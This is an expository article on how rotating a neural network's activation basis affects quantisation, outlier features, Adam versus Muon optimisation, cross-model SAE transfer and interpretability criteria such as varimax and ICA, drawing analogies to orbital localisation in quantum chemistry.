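Engineers use the freedom to rotate the residual stream to make models smaller. *SliceGPT* rotates the stream onto its principal components, the perpendicular directions ordered by how strongly the activations vary along them. It then deletes the coordinates with the least variation, along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. The rotation leaves the output unchanged, so any change in the output comes from the deletion. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) generalises the method by searching for rotations that make the weights easier to compress.

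Quantisation stores weights or activations with fewer bits, often four, which allow only 16 values. A group of numbers usually shares one scale, set by the largest of them, so a single outlier makes the rounding coarser for the rest. A rotation can spread the outlier over many coordinates. Pauling's table of plus and minus signs for the sp³ hybrids gives one such rotation, which turns (14, 1, −1, 2) into (8, 7, 5, 8). With whole-number levels from −7 to 7, the step between levels shrinks from 2 to 8/7, and the total squared rounding error falls from 2 to about 0.2.

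Mathematicians call such tables Hadamard matrices, and *QuaRot* (2024) uses large ones to remove outliers. The worst case is a vector whose entire length comes from one coordinate. In 2,048 dimensions, Jokar calculates, a randomised Hadamard rotation reduces the ratio of the largest coordinate to the root mean square from 45 to about 4 or less on average. His survey also collects published results for the language model Llama-2-7B with 4-bit weights and activations. They give its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

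| Change of basis before rounding | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Rescaling of each coordinate | 83.12 |
| Fixed Hadamard rotation | 6.10 |
| Learned rotation | 5.96 |
| Learned general linear map | 5.78 |
| No rounding, for comparison | 5.47 |

The first row uses a simpler rounding method, but the fixed rotation still reaches 8.56 with that method. The general map does better partly because its method also learns where to cut off large values.

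Quantisation works best with vectors spread evenly over all coordinates, the opposite of localised orbitals. The basis matters here only because quantisation rounds each coordinate, much as the choice of orbitals affects a coupled-cluster energy only when the program leaves out distant pairs of orbitals.

The network's symmetries also determine how much computation a rotation adds when the model runs. A rotation of the residual stream adds none, because engineers can build it into the weights in advance. A rotation of a neuron layer's outputs can't pass back through the nonlinear function, so it has to run every time the model does. For 16,384 coordinates, a full Hadamard rotation takes 14 additions or subtractions per coordinate. *Pushing the Limits of Block Rotations in Post-Training Quantization* (2026) describes rotating small blocks separately, which takes only six per coordinate with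 blocks of 64.

Rotations are now standard in research on 4-bit models. *Activation Denoising* (October 2026) uses QuaRot's random rotations by default and learned ones as an alternative. Bento and Seabra instead learn the rotation during training. This lowered Llama-2-7B's perplexity on a short text from 11.16 to 5.45 with 4-bit weights, but did not improve its accuracy on reasoning tasks when the activations were also 4-bit. Released models use rotations less consistently. Jokar reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking store their 4-bit weights without rotation and keep sensitive parts at higher precision. Meta has released a rotated 4-bit Llama, and the widely used program llama.cpp rotates the stored keys and values by default when it quantises them, if the head size allows it. Outside compression, *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) runs transformers on rotated activations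 to protect users' data.

### Comparison with the occupied orbitals

The residual stream resembles the space of occupied orbitals in that both allow any rotation, provided their coordinates are treated equally. A rotation cannot freely mix orbitals that hold different numbers of electrons, or stream coordinates that have different learned scales. Engineers can remove this restriction in the network by moving the scales into the weights that follow, but a chemist cannot move an electron between orbitals without changing the state of the molecule.

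Neurons have no counterpart among the occupied orbitals of a determinant, because nothing in the determinant acts on one orbital at a time. The closest thing in chemistry is probably the Perdew–Zunger correction, which treats each orbital separately, but only to repair an approximate theory. A ReLU is part of the function the network computes, so a more accurate calculation would not make its axes interchangeable with rotated ones.

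## How training picks out directions, and how they differ between runs

A transformer's design allows any rotation of its residual stream once engineers have merged the learned scales into the weights. Nothing in the design should therefore make features line up with single coordinates, yet in trained models some do. Tim Dettmers found that certain coordinates of the stream in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. In a randomly chosen basis, a strong feature would spread over all the coordinates and add only a little to each. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah investigated why these coordinates stand out in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023).

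### Kurtosis as a test

They needed a number for how unevenly an activation's length is distributed over its coordinates, and chose the kurtosis. For a vector x with d coordinates that average zero, it is

kurtosis = d (x₁⁴ + … + x_d⁴) / (x₁² + … + x_d²)²

The fourth powers in kurtosis give large coordinates extra weight. Numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) have a kurtosis of 3. Many researchers subtract 3 and call the result excess kurtosis, as *KurTail* (2025) explains.

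Kurtosis is almost the same quantity as the Pipek–Mezey score that chemists use. For a normalised orbital on a molecule with one non-overlapping basis function per atom, the share on atom i is xᵢ², so the score is the sum of xᵢ⁴. Kurtosis is that sum multiplied by d. Activations with high kurtosis are therefore localised on coordinates much as a lone pair is localised on an atom, although nobody rotated the stream to localise them.

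A random rotation turns x into a vector of the same length that points in a random direction. One way to generate such a direction is to draw d independent Gaussian numbers and rescale them, so the new coordinates look like Gaussian draws whatever the old ones were. The exact average over all rotations is 3d/(d + 2), or 2.995 for 1,280 coordinates:

| Activation with 1,280 coordinates | Kurtosis | Average after a random rotation |
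|---|---|---|
| All coordinates +1 or −1 | 1 | 2.995 |
| One coordinate of 20, the rest +1 or −1 | 73 | 2.995 |
| One non-zero coordinate | 1,280 | 2.995 |

If a network placed every feature in a random direction, its activations would be sums of random vectors, so their coordinates would be Gaussian, with a kurtosis of 3. A higher value is evidence that features tend to align with the coordinate axes. A value of 3 does not rule out alignment, because features whose strengths follow a Gaussian could line up with the axes and still give 3. A particular rotation may also leave the kurtosis above the value expected for random directions. *ButterflyQuant* (2025) reports that a fixed Hadamard rotation lowered the kurtosis of Llama-2-7B's activations from 8.2 to 4.5.

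### Ruling out the architecture

Elhage and colleagues ran a 200-million-parameter transformer, whose residual stream has 1,280 coordinates, on 128 passages of 1,024 tokens. They counted any value above 6 in magnitude as an outlier. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates had an outlier at least once. The kurtosis of the activations was far above 3, but randomly rotating the activations brought it almost exactly to 3.

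LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of the outliers, since it depends on the basis. The researchers removed its subtraction of the mean and replaced its separate learned scales with a single scale. The new model performed as well as the old one, and its outliers were, if anything, more pronounced.

Rounding was another possible cause. Adding a small number to a large one loses digits, so a network might benefit from keeping strong and weak features in separate coordinates. To test this, the researchers rotated the entire trained model, including its weights. Its loss (a measure of prediction error) stayed at about 3.02, and the change was much smaller than the differences between training runs with different random seeds.

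That left rounding during training. The researchers trained two more models with fixed random rotations inserted wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream. In one model every layer shared a single rotation, and in the other each read and write had its own. Both reached essentially the same loss as the ordinary model, but their kurtosis depended on where one measured it:

| Model | Kurtosis in the stream | Kurtosis in the axes of the layers' weights |
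|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | far above 3 | far above 3 (same axes) |
| One shared rotation | about 3 | similar to the ordinary model |
| Separate rotations | about 3 | slightly raised, mostly in early layers |

The second row is expected from the algebra, because a model with one shared rotation is the ordinary model with its stream written in other coordinates. The outliers follow the axes in which the computer stores the weights. The last row is more surprising, because the outliers nearly disappear when the layers do not share a set of axes, yet the model performs no worse. The outliers therefore look like an unnecessary side effect of training.

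Elhage and colleagues identified Adam as the cause by elimination and did not claim to have proved it. Adam is the standard optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights.

### Adam, gradient descent and Muon

The gradient g lists how fast the loss rises with each weight. Gradient descent changes the weights by −ηg, where η is a small step size. If we rotate the weights, the gradient rotates with them, and so does the step. Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and another, v, of the square of each entry. It changes each weight by

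−η m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The division happens weight by weight, which lets weights with small gradients move about as fast as those with large ones. It also makes the step depend on the axes.

Muon, a newer optimiser, works on whole matrices. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) describes its step by factoring the averaged gradient matrix as M = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and of V are perpendicular unit vectors and the diagonal matrix Σ contains stretching factors. Muon drops Σ and uses UVᵀ. If a rotation Q turns M into QM, the result becomes QUVᵀ, so the step rotates along with the weights.

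The arrow (3, 4) from the first section can serve as a gradient. In the rotated basis it is (5, 0):

| Optimiser | First step from (3, 4) | First step from (5, 0) | Second step in the original coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (3, 4) | (5, 0) | (3, 4) |
| Adam | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Muon | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |

All entries are multiplied by −η. Only Adam goes in a different direction when the basis changes.

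A direct way to test whether Adam is responsible is to train the same network twice, changing only the optimiser. In a transformer with 12 million parameters trained on simple children's stories, excess kurtosis rises above 100 with Adam but stays near 0 throughout training when using gradient descent with momentum. This is much stronger evidence than ruling out other causes, though it comes from a very small model. Gradient descent also needs about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so the comparison takes a lot of compute for larger models. It remains unclear why Adam's steps concentrate features on a few coordinates instead of only treating the coordinates differently.

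Adam may also benefit from the axes it is given. Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that it trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the parameter space, although some structured rotations preserve or even improve its performance. A rotation of the parameter space can mix any weight with any other, whereas a rotation of the stream only mixes whole rows or columns of a weight matrix. Adam evidently still works well under this milder kind of rotation, since the model that had separate rotations trained normally.

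Evidence from larger models is less direct. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) describes Outlier-Safe Pre-Training (Park and colleagues, 2025), which combines Muon with single-scale normalisation and an extra projection of the token embeddings. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained this way on a trillion tokens withstood 4-bit quantisation much better than one trained with Adam. Because the method changes the architecture as well as the optimiser, the result doesn't show how much Muon contributed. Muon alone might not be enough, because its users typically still train the embeddings with Adam, and the embeddings write straight into the stream.

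In *Advancing Model Refinement*, Sander, Jalaian and Dasari (2026) write that Park and colleagues found fewer outlier channels in models pretrained with Muon. Sander and colleagues tried to extend this finding to fine-tuning, but a software fault meant that both of their groups used a version of Adam, and they have withdrawn the comparison.

How extreme outliers become seems to depend on the architecture as well as the optimiser, even when the architecture permits every rotation. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) measured kurtosis channel by channel in six architectures. Kurtosis stayed below 10 in designs with linear attention, which needs less computation than standard attention, but exceeded 30 in places in the transformer Qwen2.5. These per-channel figures are not comparable with those for whole activations.

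Tolerating 4-bit rounding also does not reliably show that a model lacks outliers. In *When Flat Minima Fail* (2026), the excess kurtosis of a model's weights, a measure of how heavy the tails of their distribution are, rose from 1.2 to 27.9 over the first two phases of training. It then fell during the third, as the model's tolerance of 4-bit rounding collapsed.

### When a rotated copy goes on learning

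A rotated copy of a trained model gives the same output for every input. If both models continue training with gradient descent on the same data, the copy remains a rotation of the original after every step, as long as nothing else in the network depends on the axes. With Adam, the copy can stop being a rotation of the original at the first step.

The basis used in training can change a network's output, even when the network has only two weights. Qu and colleagues analyse SignGD, a simplified stand-in for Adam that uses only the sign of each weight's gradient, so every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount. Suppose that the network starts from zero and must learn to give 11 for the input (3, 4). SignGD settles on the weights (1.57, 1.57). If the basis is rotated so that the input becomes (5, 0), only the first weight has a gradient, and SignGD settles on (2.2, 0), which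 is (1.32, 1.76) in the original coordinates. Both networks give 11 for the training input, but for the new input (1, 0) the first gives 1.57 and the second gives 1.32. Muon reaches (1.32, 1.76) in either basis.

A researcher can't avoid this by rotating Adam's running averages along with the weights. The average gradient m rotates like any vector, but v averages only the squares of the gradient's components, which aren't enough to calculate what v should be after the rotation. For example, the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same squares, but after a 45° rotation one lies along the first axis and the other along the second, so their squares differ.

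Qu and colleagues also show that a model carries traces of the optimiser that trained it. They pretrained two language models of 561 million parameters to similar ability, one with each optimiser, and then fine-tuned each with both. Perplexity fell to these fractions of its earlier value:

| Fine-tuning | Model pretrained with Adam | Model pretrained with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.710 | 0.739 |
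| Muon | 0.719 | 0.716 |

Each model improves more when fine-tuned with the optimiser that originally trained it. Llama 2-7B, which was trained with Adam, reached 61.7% on school mathematics after fine-tuning with Adam and 57.4% with Muon. These experiments show that two models with similar outputs can respond differently to the same further training. They support the point about rotation only indirectly, because they compare different models instead of rotated copies.

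### Nine runs of Pythia-70m

Training starts from random weights, usually drawn from a Gaussian distribution that favours no direction. Gradient descent is therefore as likely to produce one rotated version of a network as any other. Adam gives the coordinates a special role, but which feature ends up on which coordinate should still vary from run to run.

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a language model with six layers and a 512-dimensional stream. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the activations of one copy, applied it to the others, and measured how well it reconstructed their activations using explained variance. This is 1 for perfect reconstruction, 0 for always guessing the average activation, and negative for anything worse.

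Without any correction, the SAE failed badly. McCann then ran the same text through two copies and computed the rotation R that brought their activations as close together as possible. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. With R in place, reconstruction recovered:

| Range over positions in the network | Without R | With R |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
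| Correlation of a dictionary vector's strength between copies | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Dictionary vectors with a correlation above 0.5 | 0 to 8% | 15 to 51% |

McCann concludes that separately trained transformers compute the same function in bases that differ by a uniformly random rotation. The lower rows of the table make this doubtful. If two copies differed only by the rotation R, each dictionary vector would respond to the same words in both, and the correlations would be close to 1.

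The weights differ more clearly. McCann also trained a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters five times to track nested brackets, with the input and output weights shared. If two of these networks were the same up to a change of basis, some permitted change would turn one set of weights into the other. McCann searched over reorderings of heads and neurons, rescaling of neurons, and rotations of the stream and within heads. The mean squared difference in the worst-fitting weight matrix never fell below 0.26, against a target of 0.001. The search left out the stretching that attention heads also permit, but the error was concentrated in the second layer of neurons, where stretching would not reduce it. These small networks therefore differ by more than a change of basis, even though they behave almost identically. Removing a given component also had different effects in different networks,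 with correlations between 0.52 and 0.69.

McCann's two main tests do not show that R is uniformly random, because a rotation that only relabels the axes would pass both. The first test measures R's distance from the identity matrix (the square root of the summed squared differences of the entries). This averages 31.99, and a random rotation would give √(2 × 512) = 32. But any rotation whose diagonal entries sum to zero gives exactly 32, including the relabelling that moves every coordinate one place along. The second test compares the eigenvalues of R, which are points on a circle, with those of random rotations. The same relabelling would pass because its eigenvalues are evenly spaced around the circle and those of a large random rotation are nearly so.

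McCann separately ruled out relabelling. R is only 7% closer to the best reordering than to the identity, about what one would get by chance. If Adam had strongly aligned all features with the axes, R would have been close to a reordering, so the privileged coordinates are apparently too few to fix the whole basis. Other structured rotations remain possible, and in a post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann invites scrutiny of this claim in particular.

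### What the reconstruction scores measure

The recovery to between 0.85 and 0.99 is the strongest evidence for the rotation account, but McCann's control experiment weakens it. For the bracket networks, McCann also gave the SAE random Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The SAE explained 94% to 98% of the noise's variance, compared with 98% to 99% for the rotated activations of another network.

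McCann reads this as showing how badly the uncorrected transfer fails, since even noise does better. The result also shows that an SAE can reconstruct almost anything with roughly the right covariance, including vectors that contain no features. A high score after rotation is therefore mainly evidence that the two clouds of activations have similar shapes once R has lined them up. This is still a real finding, because McCann fitted R to activations for the same tokens, and the fit would have failed if the copies had nothing in common. The copies share their main directions of variation. The evidence on whether they also share individual features is the correlations in the table, which are modest.

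McCann also proposes using R to transfer steering vectors, which researchers add to the stream to change a model's behaviour. In the experiments on Pythia-70m, three such vectors had distorted effects when moved to another copy without the rotation. The experiments did not test whether rotating the vectors would fix this.

### Dictionary vectors that match too well

One result directly contradicts the rotation account. McCann trained a separate SAE on each copy of Pythia-70m and paired each dictionary vector with the closest vector from another copy. At most positions, the average cosine similarity between paired vectors was 0.91 to 0.93 without any rotation.

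If the activations rotate, the dictionary vectors that rebuild them should rotate too. Under a uniformly random rotation, the partners should match no better than chance, and in 512 dimensions the closest of 4,096 random vectors has a cosine of only about 0.16 with a given vector. McCann's explanation is that the dictionaries agree while the encoders, the parts of the SAEs that read the activations, are in rotated frames. This does not explain why a dictionary would stay the same when the activations it has to rebuild have rotated.

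A simpler explanation is that all the SAEs started from the same random vectors, and training barely moved them. If two copies of a vector each turn by 16° in independent random directions, the cosine between them is still 0.92. McCann trained the SAEs on only 65,536 tokens, about 16 for each dictionary vector, so there was little training to move the vectors further.

An SAE can explain most of the variance without its dictionary vectors moving far from their random starting directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on 500 million tokens. After 5% of the training, it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its dictionary vectors still pointed close to their starting directions. In another test, they kept each vector's cosine similarity with its starting value at 0.8 or above, and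 the SAE still explained 79%, compared with 85% for an unrestricted one.

SAEs that start from different vectors learn quite different dictionaries. EleutherAI, the group that released Pythia, found that two such SAEs share only 53% of their dictionary vectors even when trained on the same model. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, which also used Pythia-70m, reports that such dictionaries still match no better than random ones once reconstruction has converged. It would be surprising if briefly trained SAEs on different models agreed far better, unless they started from the same vectors.

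McCann does not report how the SAEs were initialised, so the shared start is an inference. This inference would be easy to check by giving each SAE its own random start, or by comparing each trained dictionary with its starting values. If the rotation account is right, the dictionary vectors of two copies should match only after R is applied.

### Other ways to compare models

Training also moves the basis within a single run. McCann applied an SAE from one checkpoint of a Pythia-70m run to another, using steps 3,000 and 143,000. Explained variance was −0.86 without a rotation and 0.73 with one. The rotation was smaller than between runs, with an average angle cosine of about 0.72 instead of 0. This is one pair of checkpoints at one layer, but it fits a finding McCann cites from Kissane and colleagues (2024), that SAEs usually transfer from a base model to its chat version with light retraining.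 A chat model starts from the base model's weights, so it is less likely to end up in a distant basis.

Godfrey and colleagues connected the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another. This tests more than reconstruction does, because the later layers must use what they receive. For language models, McCann cites Chen and colleagues (2025), who fitted linear maps with an added constant between models of different sizes. They used these maps to carry an SAE over from the smaller model to the larger one, where it served as a starting point that reduced the compute needed to train a new SAE.

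Some comparisons don't involve fitting a map. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) tests whether the same inputs are nearest neighbours in two models. Rotating the activations leaves every distance unchanged, so the result doesn't depend on the basis. The neighbours typically overlapped more when the researchers computed them from SAE features than from the activations themselves, especially for models trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) mentions another approach, the crosscoder. This is a sparse autoencoder that ties the dictionaries of several models together during training, so their features are already paired.

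## What makes one basis of activations more readable than another

"Readable" can refer to several properties of a basis. Researchers can measure each one, but the basis that scores best on one may not score best on another.

### Four measures

The simplest measure of readability is how many coordinates are active for each input. In the first section's example, French text gives (3, 4) in one basis and (5, 0) in another, so only one number needs explaining in the second basis. Another measure is how well a short description captures what a coordinate responds to, which researchers can test by having a language model predict the coordinate's activity from the description. A third is the number of connections between coordinates, since a coordinate that depends on ten others is easier to trace than one that depends on ten thousand.

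The most demanding measure is whether a description correctly predicts what happens when someone intervenes in the network. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use two scores for this. They start with a circuit, a set of coordinates that supposedly produces some behaviour, such as continuing "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". Let m be the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". Switching a coordinate off means fixing it at its average value over a data set. The first score is then

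faithfulness = [m(circuit alone) − m(everything off)] / [m(whole model) − m(everything off)]

Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit off and everything else on. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 4 for the whole model and 0 with everything off. If the circuit alone gives 3.6 and the rest of the model gives 0.4, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

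A basis can make activations very sparse and still be hard to read. Suppose 512 texts give linearly independent activations in a 512-dimensional space. We can use those activations as the basis, although the change of basis is not generally a rotation. Each of the 512 texts then has exactly one active coordinate, but that coordinate only identifies the text, and there is no reason to expect it to mean anything simple for a new text.

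Having few connections does not guarantee correct predictions either. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes language models trained with most of their weights held at zero, so that each neuron has few connections. Pruning these models leaves small circuits whose neurons often correspond to natural concepts, but making the weights sparser makes the models less capable. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results and gives four lines of evidence that the pruning produces unfaithful circuits. A search that rewards only small size and good task performance can find a circuit that is easy to read but misleading, because it solves the task differently from the full model.

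### Rotating a layer

An early test found no sign that rotating a layer makes its coordinates harder to interpret, as it should if neurons are more readable than other directions. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took a network trained on handwritten digits and collected the held-out images that most strongly activated a given neuron. They also ranked the images by the inner product of their activations with a random vector. The top images shared a visible feature in both cases. For example, one neuron responded to a lower round stroke, and one random direction to a lower left loop. The results were similar for AlexNet, a classifier of photographs. The researchers concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations and not in individual neurons.

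Szegedy and colleagues judged the rows of images by looking at them, which is a weak test. Similar images tend to have similar activations in the later layers of a classifier, so the top few images for almost any direction will probably resemble one another. They also point out that such images do not explain how the network behaves on other inputs.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced visual judgement with a score. They assembled images in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each neuron, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%. They then compared these regions with the labelled regions for each concept:

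IoU = area in both regions / area in at least one of them

IoU stands for intersection over union. A neuron counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeds 0.04. This is a low bar when the two regions are the same size, since two regions of 1,000 pixels each pass if they share 77. It is harder to pass for large concepts, because the neuron's regions cover only 0.5% of the positions. If a concept covers 10% of the image area, a neuron that fires only inside it can score at most 0.05.

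In one study, a random rotation of the 256 neurons' activations in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places reduced the number of distinct concepts matched by at least one coordinate by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, which grew with the size of the rotation. If interpretable directions were equally common everywhere, the rotated coordinates would have matched different concepts, but about as many of them. The rotation preserved all the information in the activations, and the next layer could undo it, so readability is separate from accuracy. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the study, reports a significant drop in both networks it tested.

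The two results are compatible. Random directions can have top images that look alike and still match fewer concepts when one examines more of their activity. Bau and colleagues provide the stronger evidence because they fixed the concepts and the threshold in advance. But their score depends on the list of concepts and agrees only partly with people's judgement. Among neurons in this layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels.

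Godfrey and colleagues tested whether the activation function causes the drop in interpretable coordinates under rotation. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50, which is an image classifier with a residual stream, to a version without ReLU on the outputs of its residual blocks. They also tested a ConvNeXt, a newer design that has no activation function at that point either. As the rotation increased, the number of interpretable coordinates fell in the ordinary ResNet-50, stayed constant in the modified one and rose in the ConvNeXt.

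This agrees with the symmetry argument, since only the layer with the ReLU treats its axes differently from rotated ones. But the networks without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable coordinates in every basis, so removing it did more than let the same concepts point in any direction. These networks also started with few interpretable coordinates, so the number could not fall as much under rotation.

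### Axes shared by networks and brains

Another test for special axes is whether separately trained networks end up with the same ones. If they do, single neurons in one network should resemble single neurons in another, whereas networks that share only the same geometry could have axes that differ by any rotation. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) tests this by gradually rotating one network's activations and measuring how well its neurons still match those of the other. The match was best near the original axes, including between networks with different architectures or different training images.

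The agreement was above chance, but Brown and colleagues found that the correlation between matched neurons stayed far below 1. Both results could hold if training favours certain kinds of neurons but leaves much of the basis to chance.

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, found consistent axes between individuals' brains, between artificial networks with different designs and training objectives, and between brains and networks that process the same kind of input. The networks had no information about the importance of faces or food to an animal, so biological importance can't fully explain these axes. The researchers report that the axes require fewer active neurons and less wiring to later areas, and that they improve generalisation under biologically realistic constraints.

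The wiring argument applies more directly to brains than to most artificial networks, because a brain region can't connect to every neuron in another region. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) points out that many standard comparisons assume later regions have access to the entire population, and proposes a comparison method that is sensitive to rotation. In an ordinary artificial layer, each neuron has a connection to every coordinate of its input, so a rotation adds no connections, although it would in a weight-sparse model.

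In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (2025), Srivastava, Williams and colleagues asked whether the shared axes help networks do their task. They trained 180 small image classifiers, rewarding each for being either similar or dissimilar to one layer of a reference network. At every layer, the classifiers that matched the reference were more accurate, and the gap grew with depth. However, the similarity score also depends on the geometry of the whole population, so rewarding dissimilarity may have pushed the networks away from useful information as well as useful axes. A cleaner test would hold the geometry fixed and change only the rotation.

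### Rotations chosen by a criterion

These experiments compared a given basis with random ones. Chemists instead search for the rotation that scores best, and statisticians have long done the same with data. The activations can be written as a table of entries xᵢⱼ, with one row for each input and one column for each coordinate. Rotating the basis mixes the columns. Under the quartimax criterion, the best rotation is the one that maximises the sum of xᵢⱼ⁴ over the whole table.

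This is also the Pipek–Mezey score in the simple case used earlier to compare it with kurtosis, where the rows are atoms and the columns are orbitals. In the quartimax table, the rows are inputs instead, and a coordinate is localised if it is strong for a few inputs and near zero for the rest.

Quartimax has a weakness, which is that it may put much of the activity into one general coordinate that is active for every input. Henry Kaiser's varimax criterion, from 1958, corrects for this by maximising the variance of the squared entries in each column:

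V = Σⱼ [mean of xᵢⱼ⁴ − (mean of xᵢⱼ²)²]

A coordinate that always has the same strength contributes nothing to V. In the example of French text and computer code, the activations are (3, 4) and (−4, 3) in the original basis. The squares in each column are 9 and 16, which have a variance of 12.25, so V is 24.5. In the basis of u₁ and u₂, the activations are (5, 0) and (0, 5), and V rises to 312.5, the highest value any rotation can reach. Varimax therefore recovers the readable axes without using labels for which input was French and which was code.

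Word embeddings are a good test of such rotations. They represent words as vectors, trained so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. The classic methods use the vectors only through inner products, so no coordinate has a special role in the model. Szegedy and colleagues gave this as a reason to doubt that single coordinates have any meaning. In *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, Park, Bak and Oh (2017) applied several of the statisticians' rotations to existing embeddings. The rotated coordinates were easier to interpret, and the vectors performed as well as before on language tasks, as expected when lengths and angles stay the same.

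Independent component analysis (ICA), which engineers use to separate voices in recordings, first whitens the activations, rescaling them so that their variance is 1 in every direction. It then looks for the rotation that makes the coordinates as statistically independent as possible, often by making each one's distribution as far from Gaussian as it can. After whitening, the second term in the varimax formula is the same for every rotation, so varimax maximises the total kurtosis of the coordinates, which is one of the standard ICA criteria. This kurtosis is calculated for each coordinate over many inputs, whereas in the tests of transformer outliers it was calculated over the coordinates of a single activation.

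In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) applied independent component analysis (ICA) to word embeddings in several languages, to the language model BERT and to image models. They found that they could describe each embedding as a combination of a few interpretable axes, and that many axes matched across languages and between text and images. This is good evidence that the axes come from the data rather than from one model's arbitrary coordinates.

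Engineers could build a varimax rotation into a transformer's residual stream, so that the stream's individual coordinates would be the rotated ones. They could not build in whitening, because it stretches the space, but researchers can still use whitening to describe activations.

No rotation can give more axes than the space has dimensions, so separating more features than that still takes an overcomplete dictionary.

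### A Gaussian cloud and a Slater determinant

ICA fails completely if the activations follow a Gaussian distribution. After whitening, the probability density of such a cloud in d dimensions is

p(x) = (2π)^(−d/2) e^(−|x|²/2)

When the probability density of an activation vector x depends only on the length of x, rotations leave the distribution unchanged. Any criterion that uses only the distribution of activations therefore gives every rotation the same score.

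Compare this with two independent features that are each active for 10% of inputs, with values of +√10 or −√10, and zero otherwise. Each has a variance of 1 and an excess kurtosis of 7. Rotating the axes by θ mixes them and multiplies the excess kurtosis of each coordinate by cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ, which equals (3 + cos 4θ)/4:

| Rotation | Excess kurtosis, two sparse features | Excess kurtosis, Gaussian cloud |
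|---|---|---|
| 0° | 7 | 0 |
| 15° | 6.1 | 0 |
| 30° | 4.4 | 0 |
| 45° | 3.5 | 0 |

Both clouds have the identity matrix as their covariance, so only the higher moments reveal the features. The features are also hard to find by chance in many dimensions. With 512 independent features of this kind, a random direction has an average excess kurtosis of only 7 × 3/514, or about 0.04, so almost every direction looks Gaussian even though the 512 feature directions are not.

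A Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero has no information beyond its covariance matrix C, because C determines all the higher moments. For any four coordinates,

average of x_a x_b x_c x_d = C_ab C_cd + C_ac C_bd + C_ad C_bc

A Slater determinant has the same property. Its density matrix P identifies the occupied space, and this fixes the determinant up to a phase. The probability of finding one electron at point 1 and another at point 2, for example, is proportional to

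P(1,1) P(2,2) − |P(1,2)|²

Every occupied spin orbital has an occupation of exactly 1, just as every direction in a whitened cloud has a variance of exactly 1. These equal values don't single out any rotation of the orbitals or the cloud. When the variances differ, the principal components are a natural basis for the cloud. Similarly, the natural orbitals provide a basis for a more accurate wavefunction when its occupations differ.

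Chemists with a single determinant must therefore use outside information about positions or atoms to choose a basis. Researchers studying activations may not need this, because real activations are not Gaussian and their distribution alone can single out directions. But statistical independence is only one reason to prefer a direction, and it does not guarantee that the network uses that direction as a unit.

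### Neurons as the reference

The positions of a molecule's nuclei don't depend on which orbitals a chemist uses. Some things about a network, including the nonlinear functions of its neurons, also stay the same when its activations are written in a different basis, though a network has no comparable positions.

Arora and colleagues, from the research organisation Transluce and Stanford University, used the neurons as their reference. They looked for circuits that make verbs agree with their subjects in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. In this model, a layer of neurons computes a vector h of activations, one for each neuron, and then multiplies it by a matrix to get the vector that it adds to the residual stream:

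output = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …

Each neuron writes in a fixed direction wᵢ. Neurons had looked like poor units in earlier comparisons with SAEs, which used the coordinates of the output instead of the neuron activations h. Using h made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

The researchers attribute the difference to the nonlinear function, which acts on the coordinates of h but not on those of the output. The number of coordinates may also matter. Each layer has 14,336 neurons but only 4,096 output coordinates, so the neurons' write directions form a kind of overcomplete dictionary. Randomly rotating h would keep the number of coordinates but remove their link to the nonlinear function, which would show how much of the difference comes from each.

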